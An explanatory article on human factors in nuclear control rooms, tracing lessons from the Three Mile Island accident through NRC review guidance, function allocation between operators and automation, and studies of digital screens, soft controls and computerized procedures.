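# Human factors lessons from the digital modernization of nuclear control rooms

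## Three Mile Island and the first rules on control-room design

A small crew monitors and controls a nuclear power plant's reactor, turbine, and supporting pumps and valves from the control room. Human factors engineering (HFE) means designing that room, along with its procedures, training and staffing, around what people can reliably perceive, decide and do. American regulators took little interest in HFE before 1979. In March of that year, a crew at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misread their instruments for more than two hours while the reactor lost its cooling water. Much of what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now asks of control rooms stems from that accident.

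### The crew and its instruments

On a typical American shift, licensed reactor operators work at the controls under a supervisor who holds a senior licence, while colleagues in the plant turn valves by hand and check machines. Most shifts are quiet, and the crew adjusts power, tests standby equipment and takes systems out of service for repair. When something goes badly wrong, automatic protection acts first and can drop neutron-absorbing rods into the core within seconds to stop the chain reaction. But the fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay, about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown, and water must carry that heat away. So in an emergency the crew checks that the automatic systems worked, tries to find out what has failed, and follows written procedures to keep the core covered and cool.

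Operators see almost none of the plant's workings directly. They rely on the instrumentation and control system, the sensors, logic and actuators that measure the plant's state and act on it. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a pipe, the logic compares the reading with a limit, and an actuator opens a valve. Operators monitor and control the plant through alarms, displays and controls, which together make up the human-system interface.

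In a 1970s plant, that interface was a wall of analog panels. On such a panel, each important measurement has its own gauge and each pump its own switch, always in the same spot, and a supervisor across the room can see which switch an operator is reaching for. The panel does little to combine its readings, so operators have to do that in their heads. A digital workstation puts the same information on a few screens. Software can plot trends, group related readings and show the written procedure beside them, but the operator has to call up the right page and sees only a fraction of the plant at once. Many plants are partway between the two. At Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona, the owner planned to replace every control board for the liquid radioactive waste system, including its controls, indicators and alarms, with digital displays. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory had expert operators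 talk them through a typical procedure on the old system to make sure that the new one would support the work at least as well.

Situation awareness is how accurately operators understand the plant's current state and anticipate its state in the near future. Workload is the mental and physical demand of their tasks. A crew with little to do may still badly misjudge the plant's condition. The crew at Three Mile Island misjudged it while also having far too much to do.

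### The accident, step by step

The reactor in Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under so much pressure that it does not boil. Pumps move this water through the core and then to the steam generators, where it heats water in a second loop. That water boils, and the steam turns the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and a cushion of steam on top, sets the pressure in the first loop. Operators had a gauge for the water level in the pressurizer but none for the level over the core, so they used the pressurizer level to judge whether the core was covered, which works well in normal operation.

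President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident, and it reconstructed the sequence of events. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that feed the second loop stopped, and within two seconds the turbine shut down. The first loop could no longer pass on its heat, so its water warmed and expanded. When the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to reduce it. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core, and up to this point the plant had responded as designed.

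The relief valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, when the pressure had come back down, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped through it, more than a third of the water in the system.

A light on the panel led the crew to think the valve had shut. The light was on while electric power held the valve open and went out when the power went off, so it showed only the command sent to the valve. The valve's position almost always matched the command, but this time the valve stayed open, and nothing on the panel showed its position.

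Other clues were weak or out of sight. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, but a valve there had been leaking for weeks and the crew had grown used to high readings. The escaping coolant ran into a drain tank whose gauges were on the back of the control panel, where nobody at the main controls could see them. The crew also missed that valves on both emergency feedwater lines were closed when they should have been open. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes. The Commission judged that the lapse did not significantly affect the outcome, except by distracting the crew at the worst time.

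The decision that did matter, about four and a half minutes in, was to cut the flow of emergency cooling water. At around two minutes, the falling pressure had automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which pushed about 1,000 gallons a minute into the first loop. This was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising. With the pressure so low, water elsewhere in the loop was turning to steam, which pushed water up into the pressurizer and towards the open valve. The gauge therefore showed the pressurizer filling while the system as a whole was losing water. The operators had been taught to fear a pressurizer completely full of water, because without its steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. So one of them, Edward Frederick, shut down one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

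Meanwhile the alarms had become useless. More than 100 went off in the early stages, and the crew had no way to suppress the trivial ones. The plant's architect-engineer had seen during design that there might be too many alarms but never resolved the problem. A computer printed a log of alarms in order, which might have helped the crew piece together the sequence of events, but the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. Several instruments ran off the end of their scales.

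At 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a second valve, upstream of the stuck one, and the leak stopped. According to Frederick, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suggested closing it. By then it was too late to save the core, and engineers who opened the vessel years later found that about half the core had melted. Little radioactive material reached the surroundings, however.

The Commission listed the control room's design among several problems. Its findings describe equipment failures that began the event, deficient training, and mistaken actions by staff that turned "what should have been a minor incident" into a serious accident. It also found that the control room's designers had never systematically checked how well the room would work in a serious accident. A similar event had occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a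 reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the pressurizer level rise and cut back injection. They were luckier, since the reactor was at only 9 percent power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Two crews in different control rooms made the same mistake, so the details of the Three Mile Island panel cannot be the whole explanation. Both crews trusted pressurizer level as a measure of coolant, and their training gave them no reason to doubt it. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had urged the company to send operators clearer instructions on when to leave injection running, but these had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

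The light and the alarms, by contrast, were design faults in the narrow sense, and a reviewer with a checklist could have found them before the accident.

### What regulators then required

The NRC set out its response in a 1980 action plan and turned it into specific requirements for plants over the next few years. Every licensee and applicant had to carry out a detailed control-room design review. Teams examined the room's layout, the available information, the arrangement of important controls and displays, the alarms, the lighting, and the means of recording and recalling data. They recorded each mismatch with guidelines or task needs as a human engineering discrepancy, and then had to decide what to do about it. Utilities pooled some of this work. The Nuclear Utility Task Action Committee's *Human Engineering Principles for Control Room Design Review* (1983) gave them a common set of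 principles agreed by consensus, but it was not an industry standard.

These reviews mostly dealt with existing control rooms, which limited what they could achieve. A plant can repaint a panel, relabel switches or regroup alarms, but it can hardly rebuild the whole wall of panels.

The second demand was for a safety parameter display, a screen that gathers a small number of readings from across the control room. It shows whether the chain reaction is under control, whether heat is leaving the core, whether the cooling system is intact, and the radiation levels and conditions inside the containment building. A supervisor can use it to judge the plant's overall state without walking from panel to panel. For many control rooms, this was an early step towards using computer displays in emergencies.

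Changes to the emergency procedures were probably more fundamental. The older procedures were organized by event, such as a loss of coolant or a loss of feedwater, so operators had to diagnose the event before they could choose the right one. The crew at Three Mile Island did not believe they were losing coolant, so they had no reason to turn to the procedure for it. Symptom-based procedures start from what the instruments show. If pressure and temperature readings indicate that the coolant is too close to boiling, operators keep injecting water, whatever they think the cause is. They still try to diagnose the fault, but protecting the core no longer depends on a correct diagnosis.

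The accident also changed operator training. The President's Commission found that the Babcock & Wilcox simulator on which the crew had practised could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, so the operators first met that combination in the real plant. After the accident the NRC pressed for simulators that behave like the plants they represent, and in 1987 it made a simulator test part of the operator's licence examination. It also required each shift to have an engineer who could advise the crew, stand back from the controls and question the diagnosis.

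The lasting requirement for new designs is a clause in US federal regulations, 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii). Applicants must submit a control-room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles" before committing to build it. The NRC adopted the clause in 1982 for a handful of pending applications and later extended it to standard reactor designs. NRC documentation describes it as the key regulation mandating human factors engineering for those designs. The clause is stronger than the reviews of existing control rooms because the regulator sees the design while it is still cheap to change.

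The clause does not define "state of the art", so the standard has moved from gauges to touchscreens without a new rule, but applicants have to look elsewhere to find out how much they must do to comply. NRC staff explain this in guidance. The agency's *Human Factors* page lists three main documents: a chapter of the general review plan, a model for reviewing the applicant's whole HFE programme, which now has twelve elements, and detailed guidelines for the interface. The guidelines now also cover how a digital interface should behave when part of it, or of the instrumentation behind it, has degraded.

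The NRC is now revising the regulations around the clause. On 1 July 2026 it released a proposed rule of more than 550 pages, with comments due by the end of August (*Nuclear News*, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would remove some "overly-prescriptive wording" from 10 CFR 50.34, which contains the clause. Its list of major provisions does not include human factors. A second proposal, which followed in September, would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

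It is hard to say whether the reforms of the 1980s reduced operator error. They reached every American nuclear plant within a few years of one another, so a later improvement at any one plant can't be traced to a particular reform. In the 1990s the NRC built a database of human performance problems, which it sorts into eight categories. Only one covers the interface, and the others include training, procedures and communication. The agency warns that the data are incomplete, and public reports from the database cover only 1998 to 2010. The case for the reforms rests mainly on how closely they address what went wrong in 1979, which was a decent reason to adopt them but is rather weak evidence of how well they work.

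### The ironies of automation

None of these measures settled what operators should do in a plant that mostly runs itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge addressed that question in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must then monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot keep close watch for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running because the plant is in an unusual state, yet operators have had little practice because the automation has been doing the work. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks the awareness of the plant's state that comes from having controlled it for the past hour.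 Better automation makes these problems worse because failures become rarer and operators get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

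## How a reviewer traces plant functions down to operator tasks

In an American licence review, Bainbridge's problem of what to leave to the operators comes up long before anyone builds a control room. NRC staff work from the agency's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), whose current version, Revision 3, dates from 2012. It is guidance, so applicants can propose other methods. It also defines the "state-of-the-art" principles in the regulations as those that practitioners accept at the time, because a peer-reviewed standard sets them out or because research or industrial practice supports them.

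The review starts with the plant's goals, which are to keep the public safe and to generate power, and with the functions that achieve them. The applicant decides whether people or machines will perform each function, then breaks the human share into tasks. The tasks determine which alarms, displays and controls the operators need, what the procedures and training must cover, and how many people have to be on shift. If the applicant has done this well, a reviewer can trace the reasoning for any switch in the control room back to a plant goal.

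The model has twelve elements. One covers how the applicant manages its HFE programme. Five cover analysis: operating experience review, function analysis and allocation, task analysis, staff numbers and qualifications, and the handling of important human actions. Three cover the design of the interface, procedures and training. The last three cover verification and validation, putting the design into service, and monitoring how people perform once the plant is running. Most of what follows concerns the analysis elements, because a mistake in them carries through to everything built on them.

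For each of these, the applicant submits an implementation plan, which sets out the method before the work starts, or a results summary report, which describes the findings. A plan has to be detailed enough that different engineers following it would get consistent results. A company seeking certification of a standard design often hasn't finished its analyses. The NRC can then base its safety finding on the plan, but it requires later inspections and tests to make sure the applicant completes the work.

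### Operating experience and plant functions

The operating experience review looks for human factors problems in earlier plants. The applicant reports which predecessors it studied, what operators said in interviews, which problems it found and how the new design deals with them. The interviews have to cover accidents and failed displays as well as normal running. If the design uses a technology that the predecessors lacked, the applicant looks at other facilities that have it. Reviewers check that every open problem is in a tracking system, which they may audit on site. They hope to catch precedents like Davis-Besse, where operators faced the same misleading readings as those at Three Mile Island, eighteen months earlier. The review fails if the applicant defines predecessors too narrowly, and it is of limited help with a reactor unlike any before it.

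The next step is the analysis of functions, which the NRC illustrates with the removal of heat from the reactor. One way to remove heat is "feed and bleed", a fallback for when a pressurized water reactor's steam generators can no longer do so. Pumps force cold water into the first loop while hot water and steam leave through a relief valve on the pressurizer. Such a valve stuck open by accident at Three Mile Island, but feed and bleed requires it to be open. The NRC's diagram starts with the goal of safety, continues through heat removal, feed and bleed, and the pressure relief system, and ends at the valve. The rest of the example below, including every number, is illustrative.

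For each high-level function, the applicant must state the conditions that require it and identify the readings that show whether it is available, operating and achieving its purpose, and when it can stop. For feed and bleed, falling levels in the steam generators would show that it was needed, and flow from the injection pumps would show that it was running. A falling core temperature would show that it was working, and the crew could stop once feedwater returned.

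Function allocation means deciding whether people, automation, passive features or a combination will perform each function. The NRC's scale runs from manual control to full automation. In between, people and automation may each handle part of a function, automation may act once an operator consents, or it may act alone except in defined situations. Automation should probably handle an action needed within seconds of a pump stopping, while people should handle actions that require judgement. Designers may also leave people a task to keep them aware of the plant's state. In the example, the applicant leaves feed and bleed to the crew because opening the valve deliberately releases coolant and the crew may still be able to restore feedwater.

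The applicant submits its method, its allocations and the technical basis for each. Reviewers then check for two errors that are easy to make. The applicant may have assumed that an automated function creates no work for the crew, although someone still has to monitor it, notice when it fails and take over. It may also have judged each allocation separately, overlooking that allocations that are reasonable individually can combine into a job that no one could do.

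### Important actions, tasks and staffing

An important human action is one that the plant's safety or risk analysis depends on. Applicants find some of these through probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different combinations of equipment failure and human error are to cause an accident. They find others in the accident analyses and the analyses of common-cause failures in digital systems, wherever engineers have assumed that an operator will step in. These count as important even if the risk assessment ranks them low.

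The applicant submits the list and the method used to produce it. Reviewers compare the list with the risk and safety chapters of the application and check that the design, procedures and training address each action. Some applicants have scattered the actions across several tables, which has delayed reviews. Omitted actions are harder to spot. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), newer guidance written mainly for advanced reactors, warns that some risk methods record an operator's failure to start a pump as a pump failure, so the human action never reaches the list.

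Task analysis works out what operators must perceive, decide and do. It covers all the important actions and a wider selection of tasks, including maintenance and the detection of failed automation. The applicant writes a narrative of each task and derives from it the information and controls required, the time, the number of people and the knowledge they need. For feed and bleed, the result might look like this:

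| Requirement | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Low water level in the steam generators with no feedwater flow |
| Display | Steam generator levels, injection flow, core temperature and the measured position of the relief valve |
| Control | Controls to start the injection pumps and to hold the relief valve open |
| Procedure step | Confirm injection flow, then open the relief valve and keep it open |
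| Staff position | A reactor operator acts on the order of the supervisor, who reads the procedure |

The procedure step requires injection flow before the valve is opened, because opening the valve without it would drain the loop without replacing the water. The display shows the valve's measured position, a kind of reading the crew at Three Mile Island did not have.

For an important action, the applicant must also show that the crew has enough time. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves in the accident. The time required is the sum of the times for each step, including diagnosis, and the applicant then adds a margin. Suppose the crew has 22 minutes. They take 4 minutes to notice the alarm and confirm the loss of feedwater, 7 to try to restore it and reach the right procedure, and 3 to start injection and open the valve. The total is 14 minutes, or 19 with a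 5-minute margin, so the action passes.

Reviewers check that the time estimate relies only on alarms and controls that would still work in that accident, and that the applicant has guarded against bias in any times based on expert judgement. Diagnosis time is the easiest part to underestimate, and at Three Mile Island diagnosis took more than two hours.

In the staffing analysis, the applicant groups tasks into jobs. It usually starts with the crew size of an earlier plant, or a target for a smaller crew, and must revise the number as the task analysis develops. It submits the initial and final staffing levels, the tasks assigned to each position and the qualifications required. Reviewers check whether the plan counts anyone twice, such as an operator who also serves on the fire brigade, and whether any event requires the crew to follow several procedures at once. If one of the operators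 in the example needs 6 minutes to arrive from elsewhere in the plant, the total rises to 25 minutes and the action fails. The applicant could then add a person to the shift, provide an earlier alarm or automate part of the task. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) separately covers staffing plans under the newest licensing rules.

### Why reviewers examine the process

The NRC starts reviewing the design process before the control room is finished, partly because an applicant can correct a flawed method far more easily before using it. Another reason is that reviewers can examine only some of the displays, and crews can rehearse only some of the possible events. In the 2026 guidance, the NRC argues that a sound design process gives reviewers grounds to believe that these samples represent the rest.

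One objection is that this kind of review rewards paperwork. A company with skilled writers could produce an excellent plan for a poor control room, while a small company with a good design could struggle because its records are thin. The objection is strongest for function allocation. The NRC concedes that current methods give designers no specific tools for deciding when and how to use new types of automation. It quotes a 2005 paper on the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, in which Hugo and Engela called most methods "subjective and prone to error". Careful documentation shows that the applicant followed such a method, but that is rather weak evidence that the allocation is right. The NRC advises relying more on operating experience and performance tests until better methods are available.

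Task analysis is less open to this criticism because its results are easy to check. A reviewer can take the list of required alarms and controls into the control room and see whether they are there, and crews can test the time estimates on a simulator when they validate the whole room. Good records aren't strictly necessary. If an applicant did no HFE work on a feature, reviewers can judge it against design guidelines or ask for a test with operators. So an applicant can get through the early stages on paperwork, but a bad control room should still fail the later ones if the tests are demanding.

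*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), the fourth revision of NUREG-0700, contains the guidelines for the finished product. Its fifteen sections cover the physical and functional features of interfaces, from single displays and alarm systems to whole workstations. In the feed-and-bleed example, a reviewer would use NUREG-0711 to ask whether the crew needs a control for the relief valve, and NUREG-0700 to ask whether they can find it, read it and operate it correctly. Reviewers can also apply the guidelines to a company's style guide before the company has designed many screens. The main addition in Revision 4 is a section on how displays, controls and other resources work together to support a crew, including large displays visible to the whole group.

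### From lists to shared control

Designers once allocated functions using a simple list from 1951, in which the psychologist Paul Fitts set out what people do better and what machines do better. Designers were to give each task to whichever did it better. NRC staff reviewed later developments in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025). They screened 8,729 publications and kept 123, concentrating on work after 1983, when the NRC published the research behind its present guidance.

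The newer work mostly treats allocation as a matter of degree, and often as something that can change while the plant is running. The review's example is a steam generator tube rupture, a leak from the first loop into the second. Automation shuts down the reactor, or an operator does if the automation fails. The operator then closes valves to isolate the damaged steam generator, although automation could take over those steps when the operator needs to concentrate on a decision. Natural circulation removes heat from the core without anyone controlling it. A two-column list can't represent a function that moves between people and machines, or one that occurs through a natural process.

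Of the 123 publications, 111 discussed how to keep operators involved, and the reviewers report that all 111 favoured changeable over fixed allocation. Most supported letting the human decide when the allocation changes. They also tended to favour moderate automation, in which the machine either waits for an operator's approval before acting or gives the operator a limited time to intervene.

That unanimity is weaker than it looks. To keep the search manageable, the reviewers dropped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, and they say this affected function allocation itself, among other topics. They recovered 44 relevant items by following up reference lists, but could still have missed dissenting work. The papers also come from aviation, robotics and other fields, not only nuclear power.

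Nearly all the papers on keeping operators involved leave decisions to the human, so the old list survives in another form. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* explains this by the limits of machine judgement, but also notes that AI now matches or beats people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. That reason is therefore weakening. Bainbridge's reason is that operators who never decide anything will be poor at taking over, which doesn't depend on how good the machine is.

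NUREG-0711 already allowed for shared control in 2012, but it gives much less guidance on allocation that changes during operation. The review cites an earlier NRC evaluation, which found the agency's guidance adequate for aspects such as monitoring and failure detection but insufficient for judging what should trigger a change in allocation and how the operator's role shifts with it.

### Fitting the review to the reactor

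The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 with large water-cooled reactors in mind, and applying all of it to a small reactor with few operator actions could waste effort for applicants and reviewers. In 2026, the agency finalized Part 53, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) explain that the staff now adjust the depth of review to a design's safety significance, novelty and demands on people. They add that applicants still need human factors engineering (HFE) throughout the design.

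The scalable review has five steps. In the first, which the NRC calls characterization, staff describe the plant and how people will run it. In targeting, they pick out features that may need review because of their risk, their importance to safety or the uncertainty about them. In screening, they select which of the applicant's HFE activities to examine for each feature, and in grading, they select the standards to apply. They then assemble a plan with methods, people and dates.

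The NRC illustrates screening with a computerized procedure that can carry out a series of steps by itself. The reviewer asks what could go wrong if nobody examined its function allocation, how likely that is and what the consequences would be. The reviewer has more reason to include function allocation if the design is novel or the team is inexperienced, and less if later tests would catch the same problem. For an operating licence, however, the plan must cover function allocation, staffing and important human actions, unless the underlying requirements do not apply. If an applicant concludes that its plant has no important human actions, reviewers must still check how it reached that conclusion.

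That check matters because applicants may cite a short list of important actions to justify a small HFE programme, and the list is hardest to draw up for new kinds of reactor. In reactors cooled by natural forces, the important actions tend to shift from the control room to maintenance and testing. A worker who leaves a valve in the wrong position can stop a system from working even if it needs no operator. Such a mistake could be harder to notice than the closed feedwater valves at Three Mile Island, because passive cooling flows are usually smaller and routine tests may not reproduce the conditions that start them.

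## What screens, soft controls and computerized procedures change for operators

In the feed-and-bleed example, what the crew must do to use the relief valve depends heavily on whether its control is a switch on a panel or a symbol on a screen. Plants are moving from panels to screens mainly because few suppliers still make the old equipment. Idaho National Laboratory, which helps utilities test replacement designs, notes that analog controls have worked reliably throughout the plants' lives. The screens therefore have to match an interface that operators know well and that mostly works.

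### One valve, two interfaces

Suppose a crew has to confirm injection flow and then open the relief valve. On an analog panel, the supervisor reads the step aloud from a paper procedure. The operator walks to the emergency cooling section, reads the flow gauge, moves on to the pressurizer section and turns the valve's switch. An indicator beside the switch shows that the valve has moved. The supervisor would notice if the operator stopped at the wrong section.

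At a workstation, the valve has a soft control, so the operator works it through software on a screen instead of a dedicated switch. Designs differ, but typically the operator uses a menu to open the emergency cooling page and read the flow. The operator then opens the pressurizer page, perhaps losing sight of the flow reading, and finds and selects the valve among the other symbols. A small window opens with the commands for that valve. The operator chooses "open", confirms the choice, waits for the symbol to change and closes the window. Only reading the flow, giving the command and checking the result concern the plant, while the other steps are work on the screen.

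Soft controls also change the slips that operators make. An operator at a panel may reach for the neighbouring switch, while one at a screen may select the wrong symbol and open a window that differs from the right one only in its label. A request for confirmation catches an accidental touch, but it is less likely to stop an operator who is sure they have picked the right valve. In an earlier study, researchers at Idaho found that operators preferred a touchscreen but performed best with a mouse, and that the touchscreen was prone to accidental inputs.

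However, software can block a harmful command. It could keep the relief valve shut until the injection pumps were delivering water, but a failed flow sensor might then prevent the crew from opening the valve when they needed to.

The larger loss is the view of the whole plant. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, an NRC research report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, cites an estimate that a typical control room may have more than 8,000 displays and controls. A workstation shows only a few of them at a time, so operators can concentrate on the page in front of them and miss a change elsewhere, which researchers call the keyhole effect.

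Operators also find it harder to follow what their colleagues are doing. An operator opening the relief valve looks the same from behind as one opening the wrong valve, because both are sitting at a desk and clicking. Crews then have to say aloud what they could once see, or rely on a large display that everyone can read.

### The work of managing the screen

O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002) studied this extra work for the NRC in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*. They define interface management as actions that operators direct at the interface rather than at the plant, such as finding a display or arranging windows. They drew on published research, interviews with experts from many industries, walk-throughs of scenarios at seven process-control facilities, and two simulator studies.

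There is evidence that having to manage the interface harms operators' performance in two ways. First, it distracts them, so they do their main task less well. An operator looking for the pressurizer page, for instance, is not watching the core temperature. Second, under high workload, operators cut back on interface management and so fail to retrieve information that may be important to their main task.

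Neglect is probably the more dangerous of the two, because an operator who never opens a page cannot know what it would have shown. A hierarchy of screens can leave most plant information out of sight, as the drain-tank gauges were at Three Mile Island. Crews are also busiest in accidents, when an unexpected reading is most likely to matter. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that both effects could affect safety, and the NRC based guidelines in NUREG-0700 on their work. Their mix of evidence is better for establishing that the effects occur than for predicting how often they would matter in a particular control room.

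### From a page on a screen to automatic steps

With paper procedures, a crew responding to an accident may have to interrupt one procedure to carry out part of another, then find its place again. The NRC's 1995 *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* reports that operators complain of struggling to find the right procedure in the manual and losing track of completed steps as they turn pages back and forth. It also cites analyses in which procedural problems contributed to about 69 percent of reported events at American plants.

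A computerized procedure can do much more than display the text. The table applies four grades of it to the relief-valve step.

| Grade | What the software does | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Page on a screen | Displays the step and marks the crew's place | Losing sight of earlier and later steps |
| Page with live data | Reads the injection flow and shows whether the condition is met | Accepting the answer when a sensor has failed |
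| Page with controls | Also offers the command to open the valve | Acting from the procedure page without looking at the rest of the system |
| Automatic steps | Checks the flow, opens the valve and moves on | Noticing a wrong action too late, or losing track of what the software has done |

A page with live data can repeat the problem of the valve light at Three Mile Island. When the software shows injection flow, it is displaying a sensor's reading. An operator who used to walk to the gauge might also have noticed a neighbouring reading that contradicted it. Automatic steps bring back the problem Bainbridge described.

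Studies of the more advanced types of computerized procedure have had mixed results. Watkins and colleagues describe an experiment on a simplified reactor simulator in which these types sometimes improved performance and reduced workload compared with the basic type. In another experiment, more automated procedures reduced workload compared with paper, but operators had poorer situation awareness.

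When researchers showed operators in a simulated control room more of what the automation was doing, the operators understood the situation better and trusted the automation more, but they became worse at detecting disturbances in the plant. They may have had too much to watch, since they were monitoring the automation as well as the plant.

### Paper against COPMA-II

The 1995 evaluation tested COPMA-II, a system from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. COPMA-II listed the available procedures, showed past, current and coming instructions in different colours, and drew a flowchart of the steps. It could also monitor chosen readings for the operator. Researchers at North Carolina State University recruited sixteen licensed operators with 7 to 18 years' experience. The operators worked in eight teams of two, in which a senior operator read the procedures and a reactor operator worked the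 controls.

The teams ran a one-ninth-scale working model of a pressurized water reactor, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. They had four hours of training, two of them on COPMA-II. Each team then changed the reactor's power using both paper procedures and COPMA-II. Each team also handled two accidents, a small loss of coolant and a steam generator tube rupture, using paper procedures for one and COPMA-II for the other.

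Operator teams handled routine power changes about equally well with paper procedures and with COPMA-II, a computerized procedure system. In accident scenarios, they made about half as many errors with COPMA-II but took longer to start responding, averaging 297 seconds compared with 209 on paper. The researchers found no significant difference in workload during these scenarios.

The finding that teams made half as many errors with COPMA-II is weaker than it sounds. The difference was statistically significant only for the loss-of-coolant accident, and only three of the eight teams made significantly fewer errors with the software. Each team faced each accident once, so the comparison for any one accident was between four teams using paper and four other teams using the software.

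The definition of an error is a bigger problem. The researchers counted any departure from the ideal sequence of steps as an error, including looking ahead at later steps. Operators said they could easily skip ahead on paper but not with COPMA-II, at least in the basic configuration they had learned. The researchers acknowledge that reading ahead may be part of what makes experienced crews good. So COPMA-II may have prevented some sensible preparation as well as some real mistakes.

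Operators blamed the slow start partly on the software. They had to enlarge a small instruction window, click several times on tiny boxes and wait for procedures to appear. These faults show how managing an interface can interfere with the main task, and a better design could remove them. But they may not fully explain the slow start, because they should have slowed the rest of the procedure too, and the teams' overall completion times did not differ significantly.

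Operators also rated their own performance higher with COPMA-II than with paper, although they made no fewer errors. After the main power-change trials, the ratings were about 70 out of 100 with COPMA-II and 51 with paper. The NRC evaluation recommends at least 20 to 30 operators for future studies of this kind because differences between teams had made the results harder to interpret.

### Asking permission or waiting for an objection

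For automatic steps, designers must also choose between two intermediate levels on the NRC's automation scale: operation by consent, in which the software waits for the operator's approval, and operation by exception, in which it proceeds unless the operator intervenes. Operation by exception might reduce workload because the operator has fewer approvals to give.

Watkins and colleagues tested this with 45 students who had never operated a nuclear plant. The students worked through a simplified emergency procedure for a loss of all alternating-current power, once in each mode. Each student played one operator in a crew of three, and researchers played the other two. Of the 25 steps, 17 were for checking the state of an instrument or control, four for watching an instrument for a change, and four for operating a control. The software gave a wrong answer on two of the checking steps. While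 following the procedure, the students also had to watch twelve other gauges and tap any that fell below 20 percent.

The students responded faster when the software worked by exception than when it worked by consent, averaging 7.31 seconds against 8.76. They also tended to react faster to the extra gauges, but that difference was not significant. However, they felt more time pressure, rating it 28 out of 100 against 19 with consent. The researchers suggest that this was because the students had to keep track of how long they had left to override the software. That is plausible, and it means a designer can remove a task from operators and still leave them feeling more rushed.

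The experiment measured speed but not accuracy, so it cannot show whether the students let more of the software's mistakes through when it acted by exception. A plant owner would most want to know this, because mistakenly opening a relief valve matters far more than a difference of a second and a half.

In a later experiment, the researchers did measure accuracy, but only with operation by consent. Thirty-one students took part, and the software made six mistakes in 45 steps. The students got 94 percent of the checking steps right, but approving every answer would have scored 88 percent. On steps that required watching one instrument for five minutes, they scored 83 percent. They noticed only 58 percent of the drops in the extra gauges, which the software did not help them monitor.

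Yet they rated their overall workload at only about 17 out of 100, so overload is an unlikely explanation. Their attention may have wandered, as Bainbridge would have predicted for people watching for rare events. The researchers warn that designers of advanced reactors may be too optimistic about how many things one operator can monitor.

Neither experiment included a fully manual condition, so automation may not have caused the lapses. Students also differ from trained operators. Earlier work at the same facility found that novices and former operators had broadly similar workload on simple, rule-following tasks, which makes the workload results more credible. That work did not examine trust, and licensed operators may check the software's answers quite differently than students do.

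### Rooms that are part analog and part digital

Few of these comparisons cover hybrid control rooms, which mix analog and digital controls, even though many operators will work in them for years. Idaho National Laboratory advises plants to replace one system or subsystem at a time, during a typical 30-day outage. This limits lost production and gives crews fewer changes to learn at once. But it also means that an operator may turn a switch for one pump and use a menu for the next, and that the mix changes with each upgrade.

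The laboratory saw some of the resulting problems in August 2017, when it tested a digital turbine control system in a simulator of an American plant. A crew of three licensed operators started up the turbine with the existing analog controls, then with two digital screens, and finally with both screens and a larger overview display. The rest of the control boards stayed analog.

The vendor's screens used the word "reference" for what the crew called "demand", and some units and preset values did not match the plant's. Some steps in the existing procedures did not clearly correspond to anything on the new screens. These mismatches are easy to fix, but if a designer overlooks one, an operator who has used the same terms for ten years could easily make a mistake.

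Another problem is harder to remove because it comes from the plant's licence and procedures, which require operators to use readings from qualified instruments, meaning those the plant has formally approved for the purpose. Some digital readings do not qualify, so operators look at the convenient number on the screen and then check it against an analog gauge. This guards against a faulty display, but operators now have to take two readings instead of one.

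The start-up times favoured the screens:

| Turbine controls | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Analog | 42 min 49 s |
| Digital | 38 min 24 s |
| Digital with overview | 34 min 44 s |

The crew used the three versions in that order, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. The laboratory doubts this, because the operators were already highly practised at start-up and their analog habits could have slowed them on the screens. They had also received no training on the digital system and were using the old procedures. But only one crew took part and performed each start-up once, which is too little evidence to tell whether practice mattered. The "analog" controls were touchscreen images of the plant's boards, which kept the layout but not the feel of real switches.

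Neither workload nor situation awareness differed significantly between the versions. Workload ratings were somewhat higher for the analog controls, and this difference was close to significant (p = 0.067). The study had only three participants, so it could have missed a real difference. A second task, in which the crew reduced the plant's output by 30 percent, provides better evidence for the digital system. Electrical output typically deviated from a smooth trend by about 17 megawatts with the digital controls and 33 with the analog ones. Operators said they had to adjust one setting and then another on the analog system, while the digital system could follow a programmed change.

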